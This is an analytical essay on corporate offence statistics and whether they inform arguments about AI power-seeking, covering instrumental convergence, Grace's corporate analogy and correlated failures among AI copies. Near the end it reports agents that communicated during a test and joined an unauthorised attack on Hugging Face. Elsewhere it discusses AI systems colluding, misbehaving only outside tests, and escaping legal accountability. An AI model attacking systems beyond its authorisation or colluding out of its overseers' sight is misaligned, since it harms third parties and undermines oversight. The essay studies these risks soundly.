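A recession affects nearly all companies, so it better explains when companies offend than which ones do. Conditions in one industry could explain why its companies have longer records than those in other industries, but not why companies in the same industry differ. Even in Clinard and Yeager's three worst industries, about one company in ten had a clean record.

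### Lasting traits of a firm

Some companies may be habitually careless about rules or willing to break them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite distinguishes firms with a "culture of compliance" from those with a "culture of resistance". If such cultures explain the clustering, the same companies should keep offending, and their records should be worse than those of similar companies under the same regulator. A company that disregards rules in general should also get into trouble with several regulators.

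Bartlett and colleagues describe a company's past offences as arguably one of the best predictors of later ones. That helps inspectors, but it does little to support this explanation over the others, because a refinery group with many plants and permits will have a long record this decade and probably another in the next, even if its managers are as careful as anyone else's.

The Dutch chemical data are better evidence because all the companies were subject to the same directive and inspection system. Inspectors found about seven times as many violations per visit at the 33 companies with the highest rate as at the 105 with the lowest. Some of that gap may come from the size or hazards of the sites, which the researchers could not fully measure, but management probably also contributes.

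These traits need not be permanent. More than half of the Dutch companies improved or got worse over 15 years. Kluin and colleagues report that Simpson and Koper's study of antitrust cases against 43 American manufacturers from 1928 to 1981 found that offending decreased after changes in top management and was higher under chief executives with a background in finance and administration. Another study, of antitrust offences in the early 1980s, found that having more outsiders on the board made no difference. Two studies found more offending at companies with larger boards, but large companies tend to have large boards, so this may be another effect of company size.

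The Australian evidence fits companies that have trouble with one part of their business better than companies that disregard the law in general. Only two of the nine groups with offences had broken the rules of more than one regulator, and both sold consumer staples. The group with the most offending episodes had 12, all in financial services. An episode is related misconduct that the authorities dealt with together. Nine groups are very few, though, and the researchers expected that complete data from more regulators would show more overlap.

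### The attention of enforcers

Some companies may have longer records because regulators look harder at them. If so, records should vary with regulators' budgets, methods and priorities, even among companies that behave alike.

Penalty totals plainly depend to some extent on how states enforce their laws and disclose cases. Good Jobs First reports that New York's cases since 2000, excluding those it brought jointly with other states, produced $21.3 billion in penalties, compared with $3.5 billion in Texas, which has more people. Part of the gap reflects New York's position as a financial centre, and a single penalty against the French bank BNP Paribas accounts for $2.2 billion. But the states also differ in their laws, the capacity of their agencies and how much they disclose. Even New York's total is incomplete, because its labour department had given Good Jobs First no enforcement data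 despite several requests.

Regulators also choose different sanctions, which can change how industries rank. Of the 38 episodes that Bartlett and colleagues identified, none of the 20 in finance went to civil court, while all seven in utilities did. Counting only court cases would make utilities look like the worst sector and finance the best. Bartlett's team attributes the difference largely to the regulators' styles. The securities regulator relied on infringement notices (fines issued without a trial) and other administrative measures, while the competition and consumer regulator often went to court.

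How concentrated offending appears also depends on how researchers count offences. The three Australian groups with 76 per cent of the offences had 55 per cent of the episodes (21 of 38). Much of the concentration therefore comes from many similar offences that a regulator dealt with together.

But enforcers' attention cannot be the whole explanation. The Dutch figures still show large differences after adjusting for the number of visits. Where researchers could estimate undetected fraud, uneven detection explained only part of the gap between large and small companies. Enforcers may also look harder at some companies because those companies have offended before, in which case the extra attention is partly a result of offending.

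### Reading a clean record

A clean record can reflect restraint or just a lack of chances to offend and be caught. If size, regulation or enforcement explains most of the clustering, many clean companies had few plants, few rules or few inspectors. If lasting traits explain most of it, their records are evidence of restraint. If market conditions do, a clean record is stronger evidence of restraint when the company obeyed the law through a slump than when its profits were healthy and it may never have been tempted.

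How much we can learn from a clean record therefore depends on how many violations we would have expected. Suppose that companies in an industry typically have one recorded violation per plant every ten years, and that careful companies have half as many. Over five years, a typical company with one plant would expect 0.5 violations and a careful one 0.25. If violations are independent, the typical company has a 61 per cent chance of a clean record (*e*^(−0.5)) and the careful one has a 78 per cent chance (*e*^(−0.25)). If a company was equally likely beforehand to be typical or careful, a clean record would raise the probability that it is careful only from 50 to 56 per cent.

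With 20 plants, the typical company would expect ten violations and the careful one five. A clean record would be very unlikely for either, but about 148 times as likely for the careful company. Such a record would raise the probability that the company is careful from 50 to more than 99 per cent.

Clinard and Yeager's best evidence that large companies do not need to break the law is the few companies with clean records in oil, drugs and motor vehicles. Clean records in industries such as clothing are weaker evidence, because few violations were likely there.

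About 35 Dutch chemical companies have the most impressive clean records in these studies. Inspectors found no violations at them between 2007 and 2021, while the average company had 19.5. These records are hard to explain without restraint by the companies, unless inspectors visited them far less often than the others or their sites were unusually simple.

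## Whether recorded offences show companies taking power from people

The surveys counted broken laws, which is a poor measure of whether companies take power from people, because a company can break many laws without taking power from anyone and can gain a great deal of power legally. The question comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, where some writers argue that almost any capable agent with goals of its own will gather money, resources and influence, and will by default take power away from people in doing so. Large companies are a natural test case for this argument because they are powerful, pursue gain and have long records.

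### Weak and strong instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else. Money is the usual example, since it helps people cure a disease, win an election or build a cathedral. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. The weak form is that such agents have some reason to gain resources. The strong form is that they will by default gain them in ways that disempower people.

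The weak form is easy to accept for companies, which exist largely to make money. The strong form needs a separate argument. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that some values help an agent reach its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this statement in two and adds a third claim:

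- **Goal Realization:** several values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is roughly the weak form. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an extreme version of the strong form, because it requires disempowering humanity, while the strong form also covers an agent that disempowers only a town or a workforce.

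Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So to show that an agent would take power, one must show both that power would be useful to it and that it cares too little about everything else to hold back.

The argument that AI systems will seize power depends on a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks the leading defences of that claim fail. One defence is that developers will accidentally give AI systems the wrong goals. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but points out that the known examples fall far short of the indifference to people that a takeover would require, and that many come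 from very simple systems.

He adds that language models understand instructions too well to misread them so badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that can say what people approve of may still act differently in the middle of a long task.

The other defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, keeping options open is best for an agent with most goals. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay as long as it likes, and it values the three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Switching off is best in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. If the room has more places, staying on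 is best for a larger share of goals.

Thorstad objects that an agent can want to keep its options open for any purpose, including saving whales, so the theorem does not show that the agent would disempower anyone. Counting the possible rankings of outcomes also leads to odd predictions. If we add a sealed area with 100 places where the agent can only count sheep, the best outcome lies there in 97 per cent of the rankings, so we should expect most agents to retire there and count sheep.

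Thorstad's strongest objection is that agents do not get their goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that does not make a decent person likely to harm her. The objection holds only if training gives AI systems roughly decent goals, which people who fear a takeover doubt. His paper therefore leaves the strong form unproven but does not refute it.

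### Grace's argument from corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the case for an AI catastrophe by putting corporations in the place of AI systems. Her adapted version has three premises:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable.
2. The outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, and a small departure from human values can ruin the result. Goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later, such as maximising revenue, are easy to find. Even a good goal is hard to instil.
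3. Corporations with bad goals could take control of the future from people. They might do it quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or gradually, because a corporation is far more intelligent than an individual and so gains resources faster.

Applied to corporations, the argument would imply that they will very probably ruin the future. Grace thinks it points to real problems with corporations, but that people do not generally consider those problems a threat to human existence. If they are right, the argument about AI must be missing something too. She concedes that a couple of the reasons behind it, such as those about machine learning, do not apply to corporations. She also grants that companies may be safer because they consist of people, are not smart enough or are not coherent enough, but the argument about AI would then have to include that difference. She still considers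 an AI catastrophe a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely one.

Her argument assumes that companies seek power and cause harm but remain under human control, "for some definition of 'under control'". The surveys offer some support, since federal agencies completed enforcement actions against more than 60 per cent of Clinard and Yeager's companies in two years. The authorities could therefore act against even the largest companies. It is less clear that they controlled them, because most of the sanctions were mild, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

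Grace's comparison strictly requires only that corporations have not destroyed the world, which is clear without a survey. The records are more useful for the smaller question of how often companies take some power from particular people.

### Which recorded offences disempower people

An act is disempowering if it takes away the ability of people or public bodies to direct, refuse or correct the agent. Shareholders and voters can direct a company, at least in principle. Customers and workers can refuse its terms, and inspectors and courts can correct it.

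How much harm an offence does is separate from whether it takes power from people. A spill can poison a river without weakening the public's ability to fine the company and make it clean up. Dismissing one union organiser may directly hurt one family, but it can frighten a whole workforce out of bargaining.

| Recorded offence | What people or public bodies lose | Disempowering act? |
|---|---|---|
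| Late or missing paperwork | Usually very little | No, unless it hides something |
| Spills and defective products | Health, property, sometimes lives | No, unless the company conceals them |
| Tax evasion | Money | No |
| Price-fixing | Money, and the choice of a cheaper seller | Borderline |
| False accounts | Shareholders' ability to judge the managers | Borderline |
| Unlawful suppression of unions | Workers' ability to refuse terms together | Yes |
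| Obstructing inspectors | An agency's ability to correct the company | Yes |
| Illegal political payments | Some of the voters' control over those who make the rules | Yes |
| Bribing officials | The public's ability to refuse or correct the company | Yes |

By this test, most of the offences that Clinard and Yeager counted did not take power from people. Manufacturing and environmental violations, such as faulty brakes and oil spills, made up 63 per cent of the 1,860 violations by parent companies. The clearest cases of taking power fall under the headings of labour (138 companies), administrative (104) and illegal payments (12). Some companies may appear under more than one heading, so at most 254 of the 582 companies, or 44 per cent, had violations of these kinds.

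The true share must be much lower, because the labour heading also covers discrimination and unsafe workplaces, and the administrative heading includes many missing reports. Only 12 companies, or 2 per cent, had illegal payments, and some of those may have paid retailers rather than officials.

The categories in the 1979 report make it hard to narrow the range. Its labour category includes employers who sacked or threatened union supporters, closed plants, refused to bargain or obstructed the National Labor Relations Board's proceedings. All of these acts take something from workers or from the agency that protects them.

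The researchers, however, classed hindering an investigation or refusing access to information as administrative "paperwork" violations, along with failing to file a form. They left such minor violations out of some of their analyses. That is sensible for measuring harm, but a study of power should include the obstruction cases and leave out the unfiled forms.

Fortune's five crimes fit the question better. Bribery and illegal political contributions take power from people when the money goes to officials or candidates. Criminal fraud and tax evasion mostly take money, and criminal antitrust violations are borderline. Only 11 per cent of the companies had a record of any of the five crimes, so at most 11 per cent were caught bribing someone or making an illegal contribution during the 1970s. The share that took power from people in any way could be higher, because Fortune did not count the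 suppression of unions or the obstruction of inspectors.

### Borderline cases

Price-fixing is the hardest offence to classify. A cartel overcharges its customers, but they can usually buy less or go elsewhere, and courts can punish its members. If every seller of an essential drug joined a cartel, though, patients would have no realistic way to refuse the price. It seems best to count price-fixing as disempowering only when buyers have nowhere else to go, and otherwise as overcharging. Court records rarely describe the market in enough detail to apply that rule to hundreds of cases.

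Bribes to private buyers raise a similar problem. A supplier who pays a kickback to a company's purchasing agent deprives the agent's employer of an honest decision, but the employer can dismiss the agent and change suppliers once it finds out. A government can also dismiss a corrupt official and change suppliers, but its citizens cannot easily switch to another government.

An offense that doesn't appear to take power from people can do so if the company conceals it. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is classified as pollution in most lists, but the software also deceived the regulators whose job was to stop the pollution. Counting every kind of concealment would make the definition too broad to be useful, because even forgetting to file a form would qualify. A better test is whether the company intended to keep an authority from acting, although this can seldom be determined from the records.

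A disempowering act can be small. When Wells Fargo opened unauthorised accounts, it took away customers' ability to refuse them, but it gained no lasting hold over anyone, and regulators could still punish it. A finding that many companies have committed at least one disempowering act would therefore be poor evidence for the extreme version of the strong form. That version depends on how much power the acts take, from how many people, and whether those people can get it back.

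### Political payments and bribes

Clinard and Yeager's 1979 report has a chapter on illegal payments, the offences in which the loss of public control is easiest to see. By August 1976, 136 of the Fortune 500 companies had disclosed questionable payments at home or abroad. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, and Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands. Companies also hid payments from their own shareholders and auditors through false entries and secret bank accounts.

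These payments were often deliberate decisions by company leaders. Among the 58 companies for which the SEC had information about who was involved, top managers knew of the payments in 26 and did not know in 17. In the other 15, it was unclear whether they knew. In eight of the 26, some or all of the directors also knew.

The offences usually had a commercial purpose. Companies made foreign payments mostly to win sales, and Fortune attributed many of the offences in its survey to pressure on profits. This fits the idea that agents seek influence as a means to other goals, and it does not suggest that the companies wanted to run the governments they bribed.

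Not every large company behaved this way. IBM, with sales in the billions, found only $53,000 in improper payments over seven years. If the company looked carefully, its record is hard to reconcile with the view that companies take such power by default.

The offence counts include few cases of companies taking power from people. Only 12 of the 582 companies had a recorded violation involving illegal payments in 1975 and 1976, although more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 had made disclosures about payments. The two figures cover different periods, but the law also helps explain the gap. Bribing a foreign official was not an American offence until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Before that, a company broke the law by hiding the payment, so the researchers counted the failure to disclose, not the bribe.

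Illegal political contributions also led to few convictions. The Watergate investigations found that more than 300 corporations had been involved in them, but only 17 pleaded guilty. Leon Jaworski, the former special prosecutor, said it was virtually impossible to prove that recipients knew the money was corporate, because it usually came "from your friends at X Co."

Disempowering acts are probably also under-recorded because they can silence the people who would report them. An oil slick is visible whether or not the company co-operates, but an inspector who has been bribed or deceived will not record the offence, and workers who are too frightened will not complain. Records of such acts therefore consist largely of failed attempts and successes that were later exposed.

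### Power gained within the law

Offence data also omit every lawful way of gaining power. Clinard and Yeager describe companies that blocked legislation, weakened the agencies meant to regulate them, and influenced government through cabinet appointments. Most large corporations had also incorporated in Delaware, where the law was very permissive and the state had few resources to enforce it.

Large companies also frequently threatened to close plants or leave a state if its officials demanded changes that the companies considered too expensive. Such threats are normally lawful, so they don't appear in counts of violations. But when they work, they reduce the state's ability to correct the company, as obstructing an inspector does.

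Companies gained far more resources through lawful growth than through their recorded crimes. The 200 largest corporations controlled half of all American manufacturing assets in 1950 and two-thirds by 1975, and mergers were a major reason. This growth is good evidence for the weak form of instrumental convergence. Whether it also supports the strong form depends on what the companies did with their size and whether customers, workers and governments could still refuse them.

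A company that openly lobbies against a bill seeks influence without disempowering anyone, because legislators remain free to reject its advice. But if it persuades them to halve the number of inspectors, the public becomes less able to correct its conduct. Its record may even improve, because fewer inspectors will find fewer violations. A low offence rate therefore does not show that a company rarely seeks power, and a falling rate can be a sign that it has gained power over its regulators.

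### What a count of zero can show

None of Clinard and Yeager's categories covers an outright attempt to seize control of a government or a population. Even if that is because none of the 582 companies made such an attempt in 1975 or 1976, we can't conclude that the chance of one was zero, since rare events often don't happen in a short period.

If each company independently had the same chance *p* of making an attempt in those two years, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^582. That is about 0.3 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, so a count of zero is strong evidence against a rate that high. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 56 per cent, so a count of zero is unsurprising.

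The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a count of zero would have only a 5 per cent chance. The *rule of three* approximates it by dividing three by the number of cases, which here gives 3 / 582, or about 0.5 per cent per company over the two years.

This is strong evidence against the claim that most large companies will try to seize control within two years, but much weaker evidence that such attempts are rare enough to ignore. At the upper limit, we would expect three attempts among 582 companies every two years. If that rate held for 50 years, about 12 per cent of the companies would make at least one attempt.

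The limit also assumes that every attempt came to light. If only one in three did, the limit would rise to about 1.5 per cent. An open seizure would be hard to miss, but a plan that a company abandoned early might never become known. In rare cases, companies have used or sponsored violence against whole populations, which these surveys did not try to count.

The figure applies only to companies in the same conditions as those 582, which faced 24 federal agencies, the courts, competitors and a government far stronger than any of them. Grace observes that taking over the universe would help with most of her goals if it were easy, but that it is so difficult and takes so many resources that it is almost never worth trying. By the same reasoning, even a company with no scruples would leave the government alone. We cannot tell from a count of zero whether the companies did not want control or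 expected to fail.

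## Whether corporate offence rates say anything about other acquisitive agents

People who cite corporate crime in arguments about artificial intelligence are making a reference-class inference, which estimates how likely something is in a new case from how often it has happened in similar ones. Insurers do the same when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers of about the same age. In the argument about AI, the class is acquisitive agents, companies are the members with long records, and an AI system is the new case.

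The estimated chance that a company will face a federal case depends on which companies the estimate is based on. In 1975, a large oil refiner's chance of facing one within two years was about 60 per cent based on all of Clinard and Yeager's companies, but about 90 per cent based on the three worst industries. The narrower group gives a better forecast because refiners share hazards and regulators. The surveys included no AI systems, so there is no narrower group to use for them, and the companies' rates can inform estimates for AI systems only if the conditions that produced those rates also hold for AI systems.

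A rate does not reveal those conditions. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies bribe officials in some period. Perhaps only 2 per cent are willing to, and all of them find an opportunity worth taking. Or perhaps 40 per cent are willing, but the risk of punishment deters 19 out of every 20. Without that risk, the rate would stay at 2 per cent in the first case and rise to 40 per cent in the second. An AI system with the same motives as a company could therefore behave very differently if it faced less risk of punishment.

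### Law, competitors and staff

The companies in the surveys were subject to the law, competed for customers and worked through human employees. Thorstad observes that "precious few" people seek power over the whole world, partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing. Offence counts cannot show which kind of reason restrains a company, because a company that is unwilling to bribe an official has the same clean record as one that is afraid to.

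Competition can make offending more or less likely. Young thought it drove companies to crime, and if he was right, an agent without rivals would have less reason to break rules. But customers can refuse a company's terms only if they can go elsewhere, so an agent without rivals would also find it easier to take power from them.

Of the constraints on corporations, the need for human staff to cooperate is probably the one AI systems would lack most. Employees report a good deal of misconduct, as the hotline data in Soltes's study show, and a large scheme needs many of them to go along with it. If a plan requires 20 employees, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With 100 employees, it is 0.6 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would be much more likely to agree with one another. Staff do not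 reliably prevent misconduct, though, as the false accounts at Wells Fargo show.

AI systems also face constraints. Developers test them and can withdraw them, and the companies that use them may have to pay for the damage they do. Grace points out that society relies heavily on such incentives, because even people with very bad values mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable when it would not be in their interests. She expects incentives to keep some AI systems in line even if their values differ from ours, but thinks this probably works for a narrower range of values in more capable systems.

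Legal penalties also need someone to punish. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on companies run by algorithms, describes how such a company could set up a legally independent one to break the law on its behalf. The new company would then dissolve, and the algorithm behind it would escape responsibility. Human owners can use short-lived companies in the same way, but a prosecutor who traces the scheme can ask a court to imprison them. Justice Department officials credited prison sentences with ending repeat price-fixing, though on thin evidence, and prison has no obvious equivalent for software.

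Corporate offence rates are therefore a reasonable starting point for AI systems that work inside companies, where managers supervise them and the company pays for their offences. For a system that nobody supervises, the rates probably understate how often it would take power from people.

### Strength relative to the authorities

No company in the surveys was far stronger than the agencies and courts that checked it. Critics of Grace's comparison between AI systems and corporations think it fails for this reason. They argue that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity because it consists of a fairly small number of people. Even Walmart's 1.6 million American employees are only about half a per cent of the country's population. Employees also only partly share the company's goals and are expensive to coordinate, so a company cannot increase its abilities indefinitely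 by hiring.

The critics see no such ceiling for AI systems. They expect developers to keep building more capable ones, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. Competition makes even ordinary goals harder. A political party might win an election with a modest system for placing advertisements, but it would need a better one if its opponent had one too. On this view, even if the first system to surpass a human being could not overpower everyone else, developers would eventually build one that could.

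This is a good objection to treating the corporate record as reassurance about very capable systems. It is weaker as an argument that such systems will take over, because the people who check them also gain new abilities. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword but cannot seize a city alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI systems and use some of them to watch the rest.

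That would depend on whether the systems colluded. Copies of one system have a lot in common, which would help them collude. But cooperating in secret is hard for anyone, and many military coups fail because the plotters cannot coordinate or trust one another.

Grace argues that whether AI systems could take over the world depends on how capable they are in total. They probably could not if together they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. It also matters how much of that ability serves the systems' own goals rather than the work people gave them.

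AI systems might also gain power without overpowering anyone. They could obey the law, and people could still own the economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get the results they wanted. The corporate surveys can't show how likely this is, because they leave out power that companies gain lawfully.

Some people think governments are a better comparison for other acquisitive agents than companies are. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. Some governments have seized a great deal of power and caused disasters for many people, and others have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Companies have no such arsenals largely because governments would not allow it, so their milder record may partly reflect the power governments have over them.

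But many governments answer to voters and are supposed to protect their citizens, so they are not simply acquisitive agents. Every government also has power over people, so counting any use of it would give a participation rate of 100 per cent, which would not help to predict anything. A researcher would have to choose a narrower act, such as cancelling an election, and count how many governments had the chance to commit it.

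Governments are still a better guide than companies to what agents do when nobody around them is stronger, and their record is worse. Their success has been limited, though, since no government has ever ruled everyone and none has yet proved permanent.

### Companies that survived

Most of the surveys, including Sutherland's and Clinard and Yeager's, cover companies that survived and stayed large.

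Surveying mostly companies that survived and grew large could bias the rates in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are reckless. If half of the reckless ones go bankrupt and all the careful ones survive, 50 of the 950 survivors are reckless, or 5 per cent. But suppose instead that breaking the law helps companies grow, so that 10 per cent of the reckless companies and 5 per cent of the careful ones reach the list of the largest firms. Then 10 of the 55 companies on the list are reckless, or 18 per cent. Correcting for this would require records of companies that failed or stayed small, which these surveys mostly lack.

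Developers select AI systems much more deliberately than markets select companies. They can retrain or discard a system that misbehaves in tests, so the systems they release should behave better on average than the ones they build. But this selection would not remove a system that misbehaved only outside tests.

AI systems are also younger than most large companies. Regulators, courts and customers have had decades to correct a company that has been large for that long, while a newly released system is more like a new firm. The little evidence on new firms, from Hunter's English data, gives no reason to expect new agents to behave better.

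If a company had ever taken permanent control of the world, nobody would be free to publish surveys of corporate crime. The absence of such a takeover is therefore weaker evidence that one was unlikely than it first appears. This problem does not affect smaller seizures of power, because many people remain able to record them.

### One attempt among a thousand

Even if all these conditions held and the corporate record showed that each agent had only a 0.1 per cent chance of making a grave attempt to take power, the overall risk would still depend on how many agents there were and how much they had in common. That rate is compatible with the count of zero among Clinard and Yeager's 582 companies.

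If *n* agents act independently and each has a chance *p* of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the 1,000 agents are copies with one shared disposition, either all of them make the attempt or none does. The chance of any attempt is then 0.1 per cent, but if one agent makes an attempt, all 1,000 do.

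| 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of acting | Chance that any agent acts | Average number acting, if any does |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| Ten independent models with 100 identical copies each | 1% | 100 |
| One model with 1,000 identical copies | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The average number of agents that act is one in every row, so a survey that measured only the rate per agent could not distinguish the arrangements. Which arrangement is most dangerous depends on how many agents an attempt needs to succeed. If one agent can do the damage alone, independent agents are by far the most dangerous. If at least six must act, the chance falls to about 0.06 per cent for independent agents, who would also have to find one another, but remains 0.1 per cent for identical copies.

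Companies can seldom do such damage alone, because a grave scheme usually needs many employees, and often banks or officials as well. Where an agent can act alone, good motives are not enough to prevent harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each member acts on its own judgement, the group takes the step more often than is optimal, even if everyone cares only about the common good, because one member's misjudgement is enough. With 1,000 members, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of misjudging the step, the chance that at least one does is again 63 per cent. The paper proposes a principle of conformity that would discourage members from acting alone.

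Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, answer billions of queries a day, but developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands. If each query has a one in a million chance of a harmful response, the chance of seeing at least one is 0.1 per cent in 1,000 test queries and 63 per cent in a million queries in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a way to estimate the risk of harmful answers too rare to appear in a small test. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and used the ten riskiest queries to estimate the risk of the riskiest one in a much larger set. The risk was often concentrated in a few queries, much as corporate offences are concentrated in a few companies. When they used 900 queries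 to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use, so it could miss behaviour that appears only outside tests.

Researchers cannot rerun a company a thousand times to see how often it would pay a bribe, so corporate offence rates have to come from comparing different companies, each with only one history.

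### Copies or individuals

Identical copies of an AI model may behave differently, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and its copies work on different tasks under different instructions. A 0.1 per cent chance of trying to seize power can therefore mean two things. It might be the chance that the model has a disposition to seize power, which all its copies would share. Or the model might make an attempt about once in every thousand runs, in which case 1,000 copies would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one attempt, the same as 1,000 unrelated agents.

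Banks and markets that use many AI agents have a similar problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether agents that share one model fail independently or together, and whether a fleet of agents could exceed an institution's risk tolerance even if each agent looked acceptable on its own.

There is some evidence that copies of a model tend to be wrong together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

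*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula 1,000 copies would also be worth about 1.4. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, so ten agents would be worth about 2.2.

Part of the similarity came from training. When developers trained one model to prefer the kinds of answer people like, the correlation between its copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Instructions could make copies less alike. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Copies told to bet against the truth tended to be wrong when the honest ones were right.

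The formula describes how much a group gains by pooling its answers, so it does not follow that 1,000 copies have only 1.4 chances to commit a rare act. Suppose each agent always has a 0.1 per cent chance of acting, and that all 1,000 make one shared choice in 70 per cent of situations and choose independently in the other 30 per cent. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.70, as in the experiment, but the chance that at least one acts is 0.7 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.3 × 63 per cent, or about 19 per cent.

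Models from different developers may also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. The paper also found signs that some of the answers had been in the models' training data.

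*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how similar models look depends on what one would expect of independent ones. Suppose that two models each get 90 per cent of easy questions right and 30 per cent of hard ones, that half the questions are hard, and that the models have no other connection. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.38, because both do badly on the hard questions. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different model families, so shared difficulty could account for much of that similarity. The cause matters less for judging danger, because if some situations tend to make every model misbehave, the models will tend to misbehave together whether or not they had similar training.

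The similarity may grow as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language models as traders. The more capable two models were, the more their behaviour coincided in the part that did not correct mispricing, even after controlling for whether the same company had made both. The researchers conclude that correlated errors leave a minimum level of risk that mixing models cannot remove.

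All these experiments concern answers and trades, so they are only indirect evidence about attempts to take power. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models fail more like individuals. The researchers gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, including when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

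They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey measured only impressions, but if they are right, a powerful company or AI system may be less single-minded than the argument for takeover assumes.

The share of a model's error that comes from variance, however, doesn't measure the amount of bias. If one model has ten units of error, eight of them bias, and a better model has one unit, 0.4 of it bias, the better model's errors are less coherent but some are still consistent. Larger models also became more consistent on easy tasks, and the trend towards inconsistency on the hardest tasks was noisy. Most of the tasks were questions or coding problems with known solutions, which gave the models little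 chance to gain power over anyone.

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate during a test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They made up 58 per cent of the agents in contact, but probably at most about 3.5 per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Which figure to use depends on the question, as does whether to count all companies or only offenders.

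Neither extreme in the table fits these numbers. Independent agents with a tiny chance each would not have produced 700 attackers, and if all agents had one fixed disposition, 500 of those in contact would not have stayed out. Most of the activity did come from one model, and a second accounted for only about 5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* For estimating how often such attacks happen, the 700 attackers count as a single event, much as Bartlett and colleagues grouped related corporate offences into episodes.

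AI agents that run on the same model seem more like copies than separate companies. They share a disposition, though their tasks, instructions and contact with one another influence which of them act on it. Companies are not fully independent either, since they form cartels and copy each other's practices, but each has its own managers and staff. Because many AI agents can share a model, the number of separate dispositions among them is closer to the number of models than to the number of agents. A clean record for a million copies of one model is therefore much weaker evidence about AI systems in general than a clean record for a million companies would be about companies.

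### What the concentration of offences supports

The concentration of corporate offending is evidence against assuming that acquisitive agents commit grave misconduct by default. All the companies in the surveys were pursuing profit, and if that were enough to produce grave offences, the offences should have been spread much more evenly. The same objection applies to Young's claim that competition forces companies to offend.

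This evidence applies to companies subject to law, and it is weaker for those that face little risk of punishment. Before American law forbade bribing foreign officials, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 disclosed questionable payments at home or abroad. That is still a minority, though other companies may have kept their payments secret.

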